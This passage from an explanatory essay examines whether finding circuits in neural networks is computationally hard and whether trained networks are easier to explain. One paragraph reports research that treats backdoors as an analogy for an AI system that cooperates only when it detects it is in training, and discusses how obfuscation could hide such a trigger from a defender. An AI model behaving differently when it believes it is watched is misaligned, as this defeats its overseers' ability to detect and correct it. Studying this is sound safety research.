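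Many problems of finding circuits in a neural network are NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P equals NP. Many stay hard even when the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough. Requiring a circuit to match the network on every input, instead of a few known ones, can make the problem harder still. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) reported similar hardness for questions about which inputs explain a decision.

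Less ambitious requests can be feasible, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain unnecessary neurons. The full network works and an empty one presumably doesn't, so if a researcher removes neurons one at a time, some removal must break a working circuit. The researcher can find such a neuron among 1,000 with about ten tests by repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the range. A quasi-minimal circuit is useful for controlling the network, but it is a much weaker explanation than the smallest circuit.

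Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about typical networks to assume anything better. They also point to experiments in which existing search methods find unfaithful circuits. Those failures are weak evidence of computational hardness, since they could also come from poor methods or from networks that have no small faithful circuit.

### Worst cases and trained networks

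The hardness theorems all concern worst cases or functions built to be difficult. A common reply is that networks trained on real data are more regular, because the world is full of repeated structure and a network has to learn that structure to predict well. Nothing similar pushes a cipher towards structure that an outsider could recognise.

The hardness results support this reply. Training is a learning algorithm too, so if nobody can efficiently learn a function from examples, training on those examples won't produce a network that computes it. *The subset parity learning problem* suggests that a rule is learnable only if simpler pieces, each of which reduces the loss, can add up to it. If so, trained networks should contain some of those pieces. Small networks also provide direct evidence, since cryptanalysts eventually explained most of what Gohr's network does and reduced a network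 for SKINNY to eight equations. ReLU networks with random weights favour simple functions even before training, but Dunbar and Aaronson also cite research suggesting that tanh networks favour complex ones, so this preference depends on the network's design.

However, realistic inputs alone don't make a network easy to learn or explain. Cryptographic hardness results exist for Gaussian inputs, and *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) extends such results to inputs from a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Researchers often assume that natural images lie near such a surface. *Hard to Explain* reports that restricting explanations to typical inputs doesn't make the problem easier for multilayer perceptrons in the worst case. The regularity would therefore have to come from the function the network learns,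 and nobody seems to have defined such regularity precisely enough to prove that it makes networks explainable.

The argument from learning also has gaps. It applies only to what a network could learn from inputs and answers alone. A language model that has read mathematics texts might solve a parity problem by reasoning, and training that started with easier exercises might teach the rule directly. The argument also concerns the function, not the network's internals, and a network can compute a regular function in a messy way. The networks that people have explained are mostly small, with precisely specified tasks, so they may be easier to explain than most.

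Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs of being in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but find it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense. They also doubt that relearning the function would help as a defence, because the problem would have come from a similar learning process. However, the defender could study the whole training process and might learn enough to detect the trigger despite the obfuscation.

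### Failed searches and unproved assumptions

If a team tries many tests on a network and none beats chance, this is only weak evidence that no good distinguisher exists. A parity of 50 out of 100 bits would pass any feasible number of correlation tests but fail a test based on linear algebra. The hardness theorems give better evidence because they cover every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, but most depend on unproved assumptions.

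Such assumptions can turn out to be false soon after they are proposed. *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refuted a hypothesis from a paper at STOC 2026, a leading theoretical computer science conference. According to the hypothesis, certain polynomials can always be written as combinations of simple constraints without making the coefficients much larger. Jin gave a counterexample in which the coefficients must be exponentially large. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro discovered the core idea of the proof.

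None of the results about networks depends on that hypothesis. But if someone found a fast way to factor Blum integers, the pseudorandom functions based on them would become distinguishable, and the corresponding limits on learning would no longer be supported. The limit on learning parities from statistical queries would still hold, because its proof doesn't rely on any assumption about computational hardness.
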